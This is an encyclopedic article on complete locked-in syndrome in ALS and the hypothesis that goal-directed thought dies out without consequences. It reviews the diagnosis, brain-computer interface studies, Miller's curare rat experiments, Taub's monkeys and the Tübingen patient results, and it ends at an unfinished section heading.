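# Complete locked-in syndrome and the hypothesis that goal-directed thought dies out

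## What complete locked-in syndrome is

Complete locked-in syndrome is total paralysis in a person whom doctors presume to be awake and aware. The person cannot speak, gesture, blink on purpose or move their eyes, so their thoughts have no effect that anyone else can see. The condition is rare, and most of what researchers know about it comes from people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In the 2000s the German psychologist Niels Birbaumer and colleagues suggested that such paralysis might slowly change how a person thinks.

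Complete locked-in syndrome is the most severe form of locked-in syndrome. In 1966 the neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner gave the name "locked-in" to patients who could not speak or move their limbs but were fully conscious and could still move their eyes up and down. In 1979 Gerhard Bauer and colleagues classified these patients by their remaining movement: only eye movements and blinks (classical), something more, such as a thumb (incomplete), or none (total). *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked-in state* (Ramos Murguialday, Hill and colleagues, 2011) describes both schemes, then uses the simpler pair of terms now common in ALS research. People in the locked-in state (LIS) keep a little voluntary movement, usually of the eyes, while those in the completely locked-in state (CLIS) have no voluntary movement.

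People with ALS who can still control their eyes can type with an eye tracker, a camera system that follows their pupils across a screen of letters. They type more than 23 characters a minute and get about one in a hundred wrong, according to Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*. People in CLIS cannot type at all unless a machine can read their brain activity directly.

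### How people come to be locked in

Locked-in syndrome usually begins with a stroke. A clot blocks the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, and kills tissue at the front of the pons, the part of the brainstem that carries movement commands to the face and spinal cord. *Locked-in syndrome responding to endovascular treatment* explains that the person stays awake because the damage spares the reticular activating system, a network that keeps the rest of the brain aroused. The person can also still move their eyes up and down and move their upper eyelids. If the damage prevents these movements too, the person has complete locked-in syndrome from the start.

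In ALS, CLIS develops slowly. Weakness spreads from one muscle group to the next until it reaches the breathing muscles, and death from respiratory failure usually follows within three to five years of the onset of the disease, according to the review *Extreme Tolerance of Extraocular Muscles to Diseases and Aging*. Most people with ALS therefore die before CLIS can develop. Those who reach it have accepted a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that connects them to a ventilator, and a feeding tube into the stomach. Ventilation can lengthen life considerably, but Bublitz, Becker and colleagues (2026) stress in *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* that it does not stop the loss of nerve cells. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* describes a 55-year-old Norwegian man who had spent six years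 in LIS at home, on a ventilator and a feeding tube, and picked letters from a board with his gaze and a twitch of his left eyebrow.

The best figures on how often ALS leads to CLIS come from Japan. *Clinicopathological characteristics of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Hayashi, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2016) reviews the records of 320 people with autopsy-confirmed ALS, 11 of whom had lost all communication. In an earlier series by the same group, 7 of 29 ventilator-dependent patients could no longer communicate at all, so the risk is far higher for people on ventilators. The 11 patients in the 2016 study lost their last means of communicating about 70 months after their first symptoms, on average, and then lived from less than a month to 16 years.

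All 11 were relying on their eyes alone just before contact ended. In ALS, the nerve cells that move the eyes outlast the others, for reasons biologists only partly understand. Corti and Hedlund (2025), in *Intrinsic neuronal resilience as a tool for therapeutic discovery*, point out that the first motor neurons to die are large cells that branch widely into powerful muscles and that most people use for only a few minutes a day, in sprinting or jumping. Eye-movement neurons have short fibres, serve only a few muscle fibres each and work constantly. These differences are only correlated with survival. There is better evidence that certain proteins help protect the cells. Eye-movement neurons carry high levels of several protective proteins, and mice with ALS lived longer when experimenters gave one of these to their vulnerable neurons. Even so, the Japanese patients lost vertical gaze first,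 then horizontal gaze, and their remaining eye movements slowed and finally stopped. After a stroke in the pons, vertical gaze is typically the last to go.

A person in CLIS can still sense a good deal. The eyelids usually stay shut, and when a carer lifts them, the eyes soon dry out because the person can't blink. This causes lasting damage to the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Hayashi and colleagues found the nerve pathways for vision well preserved, so the problem with sight seems to lie mostly at the front of the eye. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (Birbaumer, 2024) describes hearing, touch and pain as normal, though this may overstate how well touch is preserved. In one man with ALS who had just entered CLIS, Ramos Murguialday and colleagues recorded clear brain responses to tones and to someone opening and closing his hand, but none to a vibrating stimulator on his finger, toe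 or lip. He also had diabetes, which can itself damage the nerves of the skin, so the result may not hold for others. Researchers now rely on hearing when they try to communicate with people in CLIS.

### Why the diagnosis is uncertain

CLIS is defined by the absence of all voluntary movement, but examiners cannot prove that absence and can easily miss movement that remains. *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients* (Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with ALS who could no longer use an eye tracker and who scored zero, the lowest possible score, on the standard scale of ALS disability. Electrodes beside their eyes still picked up movements, the faintest equivalent to a turn of roughly two degrees. All four spelled sentences by moving or not moving their eyes as a computer read out letters. A doctor relying on the scale and the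 eye tracker could have classified all of them as completely locked in. Relatives sometimes notice movements that instruments miss. Birbaumer recalls a wife who could still read her husband's eyes when neither the eye tracker nor the visiting researchers could detect any movement.

The opposite mistake is to see a message where there is none. Bublitz and colleagues use the term "communicative ambiguity" for the months in which eye signals persist but nobody can tell whether the patient means them. One of their patients, a 64-year-old woman, had written that her ventilation should stop once she could no longer communicate with her eyes. Some of her nurses took a flicker of her eyes as a sign that she wanted to live. Papers also differ on whether a person in CLIS can have any eye movement. The strict definition allows none, but *Altered brain dynamics index levels of arousal in complete locked-in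 syndrome* (Zilio, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues, 2023) includes people who have some eye movement but cannot use it to communicate.

The diagnosis also requires that the patient be conscious, which doctors normally judge by behaviour. The usual criteria for LIS include communication through eye movements or blinking, which is impossible in CLIS, so *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* treats a brain recording as necessary for establishing consciousness in the total form. Doctors can miss consciousness even in patients who can move. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* reports on a man with incomplete LIS who could move more than a patient with classical LIS, but whom doctors had classed as unconscious for two decades. In ALS, family and doctors have at least known the patient as a conscious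 person while the movements disappeared one by one. But ALS can also affect the mind. According to Bublitz and colleagues, 35 to 45 per cent of patients have mild to moderate cognitive impairment and about 15 per cent develop frontotemporal dementia. Ordinary tests cannot follow such changes once the patient can no longer answer.

### Brain-computer interfaces and the yes-or-no trial

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into a signal that selects an answer or a letter, or moves a device. Work on CLIS has mostly used three recording methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the combined electrical activity of millions of nerve cells through electrodes on the scalp. It is safe, but the signal is blurred. Near-infrared spectroscopy shines infrared light through the skull and measures how much comes back, which gives an indication of blood flow in the outer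 layer of the brain. This method is slow because blood flow lags behind nerve activity by seconds. Implanted electrodes give by far the sharpest signal, but they require brain surgery and carry a risk of infection or bleeding. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, surgeons placed two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes each in brain areas that plan and control movement.

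Interfaces also differ in what the user must do. Poppe and Elger (2023), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases*, distinguish active systems, in which the user performs a mental task such as imagining a movement, from reactive systems, which detect the brain's response to a stimulus. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, built a reactive system that uses two spoken words. The listener hears "yes" repeatedly in the right ear and "no" in the left, with an occasional word drawn out slightly. To answer yes, the listener counts the long yeses and ignores the other ear. A healthy person takes 18 seconds to give an answer.

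In the active sessions that Birbaumer describes, the patient hears statements that everyone present knows to be true or false, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and answers each in thought. A program uses the first 40 to 60 responses to look for a pattern in the signal that separates yes from no. For the next 20 to 40 statements, the computer announces which answer it has detected, so that the patient can adjust. The researchers move on to questions whose answers they do not know, such as "Does your back hurt?", only when the computer is consistently right 65 to 70 per cent of the time. They pair each of these questions with its opposite as a check and repeat them on other days. This format is common, but the journal later retracted the same group's 2017 report of success with it.

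Scores like these are meaningful only when compared with guessing. If half the correct answers are yes and half are no, tossing a coin will get 50 per cent of them right in the long run, which is called chance level. Over a small number of questions, it can score much higher. With 20 questions, it will get 14 or more right, or at least 70 per cent, about one time in 17. With 100 questions, it will score that high only about once in 25,000 attempts. Researchers therefore set a threshold above 50 per cent that depends on the number of trials. Séguin and colleagues cite a threshold of about 62 per cent for 100 trials, which guessing reaches only about one time in a hundred.

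A person who can think may still score at chance on a communication test. Séguin and colleagues tried their two-word system with 18 healthy volunteers and seven severely paralysed patients. Seventeen of the volunteers beat chance, as did two of the patients, both with perfect scores. The other five patients did not, although all seven could still communicate by some movement and had understood the task.

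### Learning, extinction and four senses of "thinking"

The argument that thinking declines in CLIS uses terms from the psychology of learning. In operant learning, a response becomes more or less likely because of what follows it. For example, a cat that scratches at a door is more likely to scratch again if somebody opens it. If people stop opening the door, the scratching tails off, although the cat still knows how to scratch. This is called extinction. In classical conditioning, the animal learns that one event predicts another without having to do anything to bring the second about, as when a cat's mouth waters at the sound of a tin opener. CLIS removes nearly every opportunity for operant learning but leaves classical conditioning intact, so a patient can still learn that footsteps predict being turned over in bed, but has almost no way to cause or prevent it.

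People who disagree about CLIS sometimes mean different things by "thinking." The minimum is being conscious, meaning awake and having some kind of experience. Understanding speech takes more, but a person could understand every word said in the room without having a goal. Goal-directed thinking means aiming at an outcome, such as getting pain treated or having a daughter come closer, and continuing to pursue it because it seems achievable. Learning a new way to act is a separate ability, so someone may desperately want to answer but never find the mental effort that changes the computer's signal.

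The available tests differ in how many of these abilities they can demonstrate. A brain response to an odd tone in a series shows little more than that the person hears and the brain registers a change. A yes-or-no score above chance suggests that the person understood the statements, but true and false sentences might evoke different brain responses even in a listener who was not trying to reply. Spelling out a sentence of one's own through a newly learned interface would require all four abilities, but failing to do so does not show which of them was missing, if any was.

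Under the extinction hypothesis, goal-directed thinking declines in CLIS because thoughts and intentions no longer have effects, just as a response declines when it is no longer rewarded, and may eventually stop. The hypothesis does not include a loss of consciousness, hearing, memory or mood.

Whether goals die out in CLIS matters for decisions about life-prolonging treatment. Bublitz and colleagues cite a German survey in which 48 per cent of advance directives by people with ALS named the loss of communication as a condition for ending such treatment. Others leave the matter open. One of Bublitz and colleagues' patients, a 44-year-old father, wanted full treatment so that he could see his daughter grow up, and found it very hard to say when it should stop. At 29 months after his diagnosis, he used eye movements to ask for intensive care. Two months later he could no longer signal reliably.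 An ethics committee concluded that ventilation no longer matched his values, and during his next pneumonia his doctors withheld antibiotics, food and fluids. If goals die out in CLIS, a patient's earlier wishes are eventually the only ones left to honour, but if goals persist, a patient like this may want treatment continued or stopped and be unable to tell anyone. Poppe and Elger argue that some people in CLIS should be able to decide about their own deaths through a BCI, provided they can show that they have the capacity to decide, and that this prospect might spare others from choosing to die early, while they can still move. The hypothesis also affects when BCI training should begin, because if thinking fades when it no longer has consequences, teaching patients to use a BCI before they lose their last eye movement might preserve their ability to want things as well as to ask for them.

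## From paralysed rats to the extinction hypothesis

Part of the case for the extinction hypothesis rests on rat experiments whose results the original researchers could not later reproduce. In the 1960s the American psychologist Neal Miller set out to test whether animals can learn to control their internal organs for a reward. Most psychologists thought that rewards could train the muscles that move the body, but that the heart, gut and glands could learn only by classical conditioning.

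### The curare experiments

A rat that speeds up its heart to earn a reward may have done so by tensing its muscles or breathing faster. Miller's group ruled this out with curare, a plant poison that stops nerves from activating the muscles that move the body. A rat given enough curare cannot breathe, so they kept it on a ventilator. Its heart kept beating, and they believed that it stayed awake. Because it could not eat, they rewarded it with a brief electrical pulse to a part of the brain that rats will work to have stimulated. Some rats received a pulse each time their heart rate rose past a set level, and others each time it fell.

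The first effect was small. Jay Trowill, who worked with Miller, matched each rewarded rat with a "yoked" control, a second rat that received the same pulses at the same moments regardless of its own heart rate. William Hahn, a critic of the experiments, points out that the rats rewarded for a faster heart gained only about 6 beats a minute, while their controls lost about 20. Most of the difference between the groups therefore came from the drop in the controls' heart rates.

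Miller and Leo DiCara then rewarded tiny changes at first and raised the requirement step by step. They reported heart rate changes of about 20 per cent in both directions. They also reported that paralysed rats had learned to widen the blood vessels of one ear and not the other. If rats could do this, doctors could hope to teach patients to lower their own blood pressure.

Around 1970 the effect began to shrink with each repetition, until almost nothing was left. Miller and a younger colleague, Barry Dworkin, spent years looking for the cause, and in 1986 they reported that they could not reproduce the learning. In other laboratories, the heart rates of paralysed rats diverged under reward or punishment in some experiments but not in others. Some researchers suspected the drug, because curare can block the vagus nerve, which normally slows the heart. In one study that Hahn discusses, the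 paralysed rats' hearts averaged about 460 beats a minute and showed no significant learned response.

Many researchers were then promoting biofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of a bodily function and learn to change it. Birbaumer, Ramos Murguialday and Cohen (2008) write in *Brain–computer interface in paralysis* that the failure with the rats, together with exaggerated claims about patients, virtually ended public funding for biofeedback research and prevented large controlled trials.

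### From rats to patients

Birbaumer had built his career on neurofeedback, a kind of biofeedback that trains brain activity and did seem to work. His group trained people with epilepsy whom drugs had not helped, by showing them slow shifts in their brain's electrical activity as a rocket moving up or down a screen. The training took more than 50 hours. As Birbaumer tells it, almost all the patients learned to reduce their seizures and 35 per cent stopped having them. He reasoned that anyone with such control over a brain signal could also use it to pick letters, and some people in LIS did.

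By 2008 Birbaumer's group knew of no convincing success with people in CLIS, apart from one study that had not clearly defined which patients were in CLIS. In that year's review, Birbaumer and colleagues suggested that this failure and the failure with the rats might have the same cause. They wrote that goal-directed and voluntary thinking may die out over time when nothing rewards it, and called this "a hypothesis worth testing in the future".

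Birbaumer had already proposed the idea in a 2006 review, *Breaking the silence*, and he developed it with Piccione, Silvoni and Wildgruber in *Ideomotor silence* (2012). In the summary of the 2012 paper, they call their ideas "some speculations" but also refer to evidence that learned responses and intentional thinking die out in people with ALS after long complete paralysis.

The "ideomotor" in the title refers to a nineteenth-century theory of how people come to act on purpose. William James gave the best-known version in 1890. The theory holds that the idea of an action is built from memories of how the action felt and what it caused. For example, a baby's arm first moves by reflex or accident. The baby feels it move and sees a rattle swing, and the brain links the movement to these effects. Later, thinking of the swinging rattle is enough to start the movement.

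Silvoni and colleagues, who include Birbaumer, describe a modern version as a loop. A stimulus prompts a response, the response has an effect, and the brain compares this effect with the one it anticipated. Any mismatch changes the plan for the next response. For example, a woman in LIS who feels too hot might look towards the window. If her carer draws the curtain instead of opening the window, she looks again, for longer. In CLIS she still feels the heat and may still want the window open, but nothing she does reaches the carer. She therefore cannot compare an effect with the one she wanted, or use the difference to improve her next attempt.

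Birbaumer also draws on a stronger idea, the motor theory of thought. The psychologist Margaret Washburn argued in 1916 that all thinking originates in movements, some of them too small to see. Birbaumer opens his 2024 review with her 1928 statement that "whatever interferes with tentative movements will inhibit all thinking".

The two theories have different implications for CLIS. If thinking depends on tiny muscle movements, it should stop as soon as the muscles do. Doctors have tested this by giving people curare. If movement is needed only to form the idea of an action, the idea could survive long after movement is lost. It would then fade only through a separate process, which Birbaumer suggests is extinction.

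### The argument and its predictions

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A goal-directed thought is a learned response. People go on having such thoughts because acting on them has brought results.
2. A response learned in this way declines once results stop following it.
3. In CLIS, nothing that a person intends or attempts has a result.
4. Goal-directed thoughts therefore decline in CLIS and, if it lasts long enough, die out.

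The idea that a thought is a kind of response comes from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Birbaumer holds that a conscious, deliberate thought always forms a unit with an action and its immediate consequence. In *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)*, Birbaumer and Hummel suggest where in the brain the decline might occur. They borrow the notion of a "thought pump" from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg and place it in the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures involved in habits. They argue that this pump may at least partly extinguish in CLIS.

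Four predictions follow. People already in CLIS should be unable to learn through trial and reward a new way of controlling a BCI. Their results should be worse the longer they have been completely paralysed. A BCI skill learned while they could still move their eyes should carry over into CLIS, as Birbaumer and colleagues pointed out in 2008. Finally, classical conditioning should still work.

Failure to learn a BCI in CLIS is weak evidence for the hypothesis on its own, because it has many other possible causes, such as disrupted sleep. *Locked Out* (Johansson, Soekadar and Clausen, 2017) describes continuous recordings from electrodes on the brain of one person in CLIS, whose deep sleep had broken into fragments that also occurred during the day and sometimes lasted only tens of seconds. A patient who falls asleep during a question cannot answer it, even if they can still think in a goal-directed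 way. A decline over the years is ambiguous too, because ALS may be damaging the brain over the same period. A patient who kept a skill from before CLIS but could not learn a new one would fit the hypothesis better than these other explanations, because poor sleep and brain damage should disrupt both skills. Even then, the patient might fail only because learning something new is usually harder than repeating something familiar.

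Birbaumer's group tried to use the prediction about classical conditioning to develop a way of communicating. In semantic classical conditioning, the method used in *Semantic Classical Conditioning and Brain-Computer Interface Control*, researchers follow true statements with one stimulus and false statements with another, hoping the brain will come to respond differently to each. They can then say "Your back hurts" and look for either response. Based on preliminary data, *Ideomotor silence* proposes this as the only means of communication left after long complete paralysis. Success with the method could not settle whether a patient still had goals, because the listener has to understand the sentence but does not have to try to reply.

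Silvoni and colleagues believe that a single patient could disprove the hypothesis by entering CLIS without having used the BCI in question and then learning to communicate through it by trial and reward. They concede that the first version of the hypothesis did not clearly define how long complete paralysis must last before goals die out. Its defenders could therefore answer any success by saying that the patient had not been paralysed for long enough.

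Other authors have described the hypothesis in stronger terms. Johansson and colleagues take it to mean that the will vanishes over time. *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback* presents it as the claim that all voluntary mental activity, including imagery, ceases once a patient has entered CLIS. One patient who imagined something on request in the first week of CLIS would refute that version but would not count against the gradual one. Birbaumer has since revised his own view, after a man in CLIS learned to spell with implanted electrodes.

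### How fast a goal might fade

A simple learning rule gives a feel for what extinction would involve. Let V stand for how strongly a person expects an attempt to succeed, on a scale from 0 to 1. After every attempt, V moves part of the way towards what actually happened:

V ← V + a(r − V)

The result r is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if nothing happens. The learning rate a is the share of the gap between V and r that closes with each attempt. Suppose a man has just lost his last eye movement. Until now his calls for attention have always worked, so V starts at 1, and his learning rate is 0.1. In CLIS, r is 0 every time, so each attempt multiplies V by 0.9. V falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and is below one half after seven attempts. After 22 attempts, it is 0.098, about a tenth of its original value.

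Under this rule, the decline depends on the number of attempts rather than the number of days. If the man calls for help 22 times on his first afternoon in CLIS, he will have almost given up by evening. A wish that he tries to act on only once a month will take nearly two years to fade as far. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured a learning rate in CLIS. But anyone who thinks that goals take months or years to die out needs to estimate how often patients try.

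V may not always fall to 0. Carers turn patients over, clear their airways and put music on without being asked, and sometimes they do so just after the patient has wished for it. If one wish in four came true by coincidence, V would level off at around 0.25. But a patient might realise that this is a coincidence by noticing that the carer comes just as often when the patient has not wished for anything.

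### Suppressed or erased

The rule has an important flaw, which is that it predicts past experience will barely speed up relearning. Suppose that after those 22 failures the man receives a BCI that works perfectly, so that r is now 1 every time. Under the rule, he needs 21 attempts to bring V back up to 0.9. Someone who had never called for anyone, and so started from 0, would need 22, only one more than a man with decades of experience.

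Animals usually relearn an extinguished response much faster than they first learned it. The response also often comes back after a rest, which is called spontaneous recovery, and it can return when the animal is somewhere other than where the rewards stopped. The psychologist Mark Bouton concludes that during extinction the animal learns that the response does not work here and now, and that this new learning suppresses the original learning without erasing it.

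If goal-directed thinking follows the same pattern, people in CLIS do not lose it permanently. It should return when something they do begins to have an effect, which is a reason to keep offering BCIs to people who have been in CLIS for years. Getting started is difficult because a reward can strengthen only a response that occurs, and someone who has stopped trying may never produce the brain signal that the BCI is set up to reward.

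Giving up on a method is also different from giving up on a goal. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever because no food arrives is still hungry and will eat if given food. In the same way, a father in CLIS might stop trying to call his daughter over and still want her to come. Extinction gives a reason to expect less trying in CLIS, but Birbaumer needs a further argument to conclude that the wanting fades as well. Ideomotor theory provides one only if the idea of an outcome cannot persist without the action that used to bring it about.

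### Problems with the rat evidence

The rats offer little support for any of this. Miller's group rewarded them whenever they made the right response, whereas the efforts of a person in CLIS achieve nothing. The rats' failure to learn something new while a reward was available is not extinction.

The timing does not fit either. The rats were healthy until the injection and then spent a few hours paralysed, whereas Birbaumer and colleagues had in mind a gradual loss. A rat in its first hour under curare had spent its whole life getting results by moving. If its goals could die out that quickly, so could those of a patient on the first day of CLIS, and there would be little reason to predict that results get worse with longer paralysis.

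A change in heart rate is also very different from a thought. Perhaps no reward can train the heart directly, even in a rat that can move freely, as most psychologists believed before Miller began. Or perhaps curare and the ventilator disturbed the rats' hearts too much for any learning to be visible. Either would explain what Dworkin and Miller found without supposing that the rats had stopped pursuing goals.

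Had Miller's early results held up, they would have been a clear case of an animal learning through reward while completely paralysed, which the hypothesis rules out in people. Dworkin and Miller's failure to replicate these results removed this counterexample but provided no evidence of extinction.

### Thoughts with private results

Many thoughts have results that only the thinker notices, even though nothing a person in CLIS intends has a result that others can see. Someone can work out 17 times 6 by adding 60 and 42, and know that they have the answer. They can search their memory for a schoolteacher's name until it comes to them, or try to recall a face and succeed. Each time they have achieved a goal without moving a muscle. Birbaumer himself leaves room for this when he discusses self-control, where he describes thinking as a way to put off an immediate reaction and solve problems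 "purely" internally, using what one has already learned, for the sake of a more useful action later.

His defenders could reply that these private rewards depend on public ones. A rat will work for a click that has always come before food, but it stops once the food no longer follows. Perhaps people enjoy solving problems only because solutions have been useful to them, and the enjoyment fades when they can no longer use any. This seems plausible for some thoughts, such as planning what to say in a conversation that will never take place, but less so for recalling a loved one's face, which was never mainly a means to anything else.

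A narrower hypothesis, limited to thoughts aimed at changing something outside the person's head, would avoid the problem. It could still explain why people in CLIS fail to learn to use a BCI, since using one means trying to affect the world. But a patient who had stopped trying to reach other people could still be doing sums, reliving a holiday or composing a letter, and no one could tell from a failed BCI session whether they were.

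### A person paralysed from birth

In his 2024 review, Birbaumer defends the link between movement and thought with a thought experiment about someone who has been completely paralysed since birth and has only ever been carried in and out of their house on a stretcher. He concludes that this person could never form the idea of a house, because perceiving it would not be enough. But this conclusion depends on his definition of a thought as a recurring concept or perception "based on movements". Under that definition, a person who has never moved cannot have thoughts, whatever is going on in their mind, so readers who do not accept it have no reason to agree with him.

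His second example is a child who has been paralysed since before birth and is injured for the first time. The child cannot pull away or cry, so nobody comes to help. Birbaumer asks whether this child could ever imagine pain. Recordings show that the brain responds strongly to unpleasant stimuli even before birth, but he thinks these responses might be reflexes that carry no meaning for the child. He also writes that phantom pain, which amputees feel in a limb they no longer have, does not develop in people born without a limb or in amputees whose limb did not hurt before or during its loss. He infers that a memory of pain has to include the injury, the defensive movement and the response of other people. A simpler explanation is that a limb that never hurt has left no pain to remember, whether or not its owner ever moved it.

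Even if Birbaumer is right about both examples, they concern people who never had the chance to acquire an idea, whereas someone who develops ALS at 50 has walked in and out of houses for decades. Movement could be necessary for forming an idea without being necessary for keeping it. People who go blind in middle age, for example, can still picture a face that they learned by sight. Birbaumer's own remarks on phantom limbs also suggest this. He writes that because memory stores the past movements of a missing arm or leg, the limb "can be activated in imagination at any time".

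### Taub's monkeys

Birbaumer finds a closer parallel to CLIS in monkeys that stopped using one of their arms. In the 1960s the American psychologist Edward Taub cut the nerves that carry sensation from one of a monkey's arms to its spinal cord. The nerves that move the arm were intact, but the monkey behaved as though the arm were paralysed. This is known as learned non-use. The monkey's first attempts with the numb arm failed, which discouraged it from trying again, while it could always get food with its good arm.

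Taub then put the good arm in a sling for several weeks. The monkey had to reach for food with the numb arm, failed many times, finally got some to its mouth, and went back to using the arm. Therapists now treat some stroke patients the same way, by restraining the good arm so that the patient has to use the weak one. Birbaumer believes the sling revived the thought of moving as well as the movement.

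The monkeys are better evidence than the rats because they show that repeated failure can suppress an ability that is physically intact. But they could move the arm and not feel it, whereas people in CLIS can generally feel their arms and not move them. The monkeys also had a good arm, whose successes helped to push the numb one out of use, while people in CLIS have no working alternative that could displace their failed attempts. And the monkeys kept pursuing food. They gave up only one way of getting it, and resumed it within weeks when they had no other choice, roughly as one would expect from Bouton's account of extinction.

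To study the effect of damage before birth, Taub also cut the sensory nerves of one arm in a monkey fetus and returned the fetus to the womb. According to Birbaumer, a dispute over animal welfare ended the research before anyone could find out whether a sling would have led the young monkey to use the arm. He thinks that success would have been a reason to believe that thought can reawaken in people who have been completely paralysed for a long time. The evidence would have been indirect, since the monkey would still have had three good limbs and a lifetime of getting results with them. For a person in CLIS, the closest equivalent to Taub's sling is a BCI that rewards even a faint signal in the right direction for long enough to give the person a reason to start trying again.

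## The Tübingen patients who could not learn to use an interface

In 1999 Birbaumer's group at the University of Tübingen in Germany reported that two people with ALS in LIS had learned to spell with their brain activity alone. Birbaumer and colleagues recount that a computer presented strings of letters, and the patients picked the ones they wanted by changing their slow cortical potentials, electrical shifts that the group's epilepsy patients had already learned to control. According to *Performance of brain-computer communication in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Silvoni, 2017), the group reported accuracies between 77 and 91 per cent a year later for five people with advanced ALS on ventilators. These results raised hopes that people in CLIS could learn to spell this way too.

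The training was pure operant learning. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Iversen, Ghanayim and colleagues, 2008) describes a version used with a 44-year-old man who could still move his eyes and, slightly, one foot. Each trial lasted five seconds. The screen showed two targets, one above the other, and a cursor that stayed still for the first two seconds while the computer took a baseline reading from the top of the man's head. The cursor then moved from left to right, rising towards the upper target if his brain's slow potential became more negative than the baseline and sinking towards the lower one if the potential became more positive. When he hit the correct target, a smiley face appeared for a fifth of a second. The computer rejected and repeated any trial contaminated by an eye movement or a swallow.

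The man had trained for several months before this study and could match identical pictures with almost no errors. Iversen and colleagues then asked him to work out arbitrary pairings, such as a dollar sign with a blue disc. The first set took him 11 sessions of 70 trials, and they had to split it into smaller parts. A second set, which paired the discs with shapes, took two sessions. He then scored at least 90 per cent on combinations that nobody had taught him. He could therefore still learn new rules by trial and reward when he could hardly move. But the task also required him to see the targets, the cursor and the smiley, and someone in CLIS whose corneas have dried out may see none of them.

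### Thirty-five patients, seven of them in CLIS

Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, combined results from 29 people with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases, whose physical impairment ranged up to CLIS. Most trained with slow cortical potentials. More recent patients used either the rhythms over the brain's movement areas, which weaken when a person imagines moving, or the P300, a brain response about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus the person has been waiting for.

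Silvoni explains that Kübler and Birbaumer judged success in two ways. They asked whether a patient's score was too high to be guesswork, and whether it reached 70 per cent, which BCI researchers commonly treat as the minimum for useful communication. A score that passes the first test may still be too low for a family to rely on.

Across all 35 patients, greater impairment correlated strongly with worse performance. Seven of the patients were in CLIS, and none of them regained even yes-or-no communication. The correlation disappeared when Kübler and Birbaumer left these seven out, and it did not return when they added patients from other research groups. They concluded that people can learn to control their brain activity for communication at every stage of paralysis except CLIS.

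A few patients at one end of a scale can produce a correlation that is absent everywhere else. In an invented example, a study has eight patients at each of five grades of impairment. Six of the eight succeed at each of the first four grades, and nobody succeeds at the fifth. The correlation between impairment and success is then −0.43 across all 40 patients, but zero among the 32 in the first four grades. The Tübingen results roughly follow this pattern, with success dropping sharply at the last grade instead of declining gradually.

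The sudden drop in performance between LIS and complete locked-in syndrome is the best argument for the extinction hypothesis in these data. If paralysis gradually eroded the ability to learn, people in LIS should have done worse than people who could still use their hands. Under the extinction hypothesis they need not, because someone with one working eye muscle can still call a carer and be answered, and intentions stop having results only when the last movement is lost.

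However, several other things change at the same moment. A person who can still signal can tell the trainer that the task makes no sense, that the sound is too quiet or that they need to rest. In CLIS the trainer has to guess all of this, and also whether the patient is awake. Extinction should take time, so knowing how long each of the seven had been in CLIS when training began could help distinguish it from these other causes.

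In 2006, Birbaumer had considered two explanations for the failures, either a decline in mental ability, alertness and attention, or extinction. Silvoni, whose thesis Birbaumer examined, writes that the group's later research started from extinction partly because studies had found cognitive decline in only about half of people with ALS, and mostly in a mild form. This is a weak reason to prefer extinction, because most of those studies tested people who could still answer, and a decline that affects half of patients could explain several of the seven failures. Both explanations also leave out causes that Silvoni lists elsewhere in the thesis, such as damaged corneas and disrupted sleep.

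The outside researchers Marchetti and Priftis later found the same gap in the evidence. In *Brain-computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, they pooled 27 studies published up to June 2013. Average accuracy among people with ALS was about 70 per cent, with no significant improvement over 15 years of research. They also found eight people in CLIS, some of whom may be among the Tübingen seven, and these eight did not score significantly better than chance. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because with only eight cases a test of this kind would miss a moderate real effect about three times in four.

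### Electrodes under the skull

People in CLIS may have been producing the right signal, but the skull may have blurred it too much for the computer to read. Birbaumer's group tried to get around the skull by giving two people in CLIS epidural electrodes, which lie beneath the skull but outside the brain's tough outer membrane, over the left frontal part of the brain. The group reports that this did not improve the patients' ability to communicate, but does so in a single sentence citing unpublished data, so a reader cannot tell how long the two patients trained or what they were asked to do.

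In *Classifying EEG and ECoG Signals without Subject Training for Fast BCI Implementation*, Hill, Lal and colleagues (2006) made a more systematic comparison between 11 people who were not paralysed and five paralysed people who had been unable to communicate for some time. Three of the first group and one of the second had electrodes on the surface of the brain, and the others wore them on the scalp. Each person imagined movements during a single recording session, and a program then looked for patterns that distinguished one imagined movement from another. The program found them easily in most of the people who were not paralysed but failed with all five who were.

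Hill and colleagues tested whether the patients already produced a readable signal when asked to imagine something, not operant learning, since a single session leaves almost no time to learn by reward. Someone whose goal-directed thinking had died out would not produce such a signal, because imagining a movement on request is a deliberate act. But neither would someone who was asleep, or who was trying hard with a motor cortex that ALS had damaged. Kübler and Birbaumer were also among Hill's co-authors, and the five patients may overlap with the seven in the 2008 analysis, so adding the two groups to get 12 failures would probably count some people twice.

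One study from those years, which Birbaumer and colleagues noted as an exception in their 2008 review, suggested that some patients in CLIS could answer questions. Its researchers asked 17 patients whom they described as totally locked in to answer yes or no by raising or lowering the oxygen level in the blood of the brain, which they measured with infrared light. In seven of the 17, a program applied to the recordings afterwards separated yes from no with 70 per cent accuracy. The study's vague definition of CLIS is a real weakness, because a patient with slight remaining eye movement is not in CLIS. But if even two or three of the successful patients were truly in CLIS, it was never correct to say that no such patient can answer.

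### Hearing and understanding without answering

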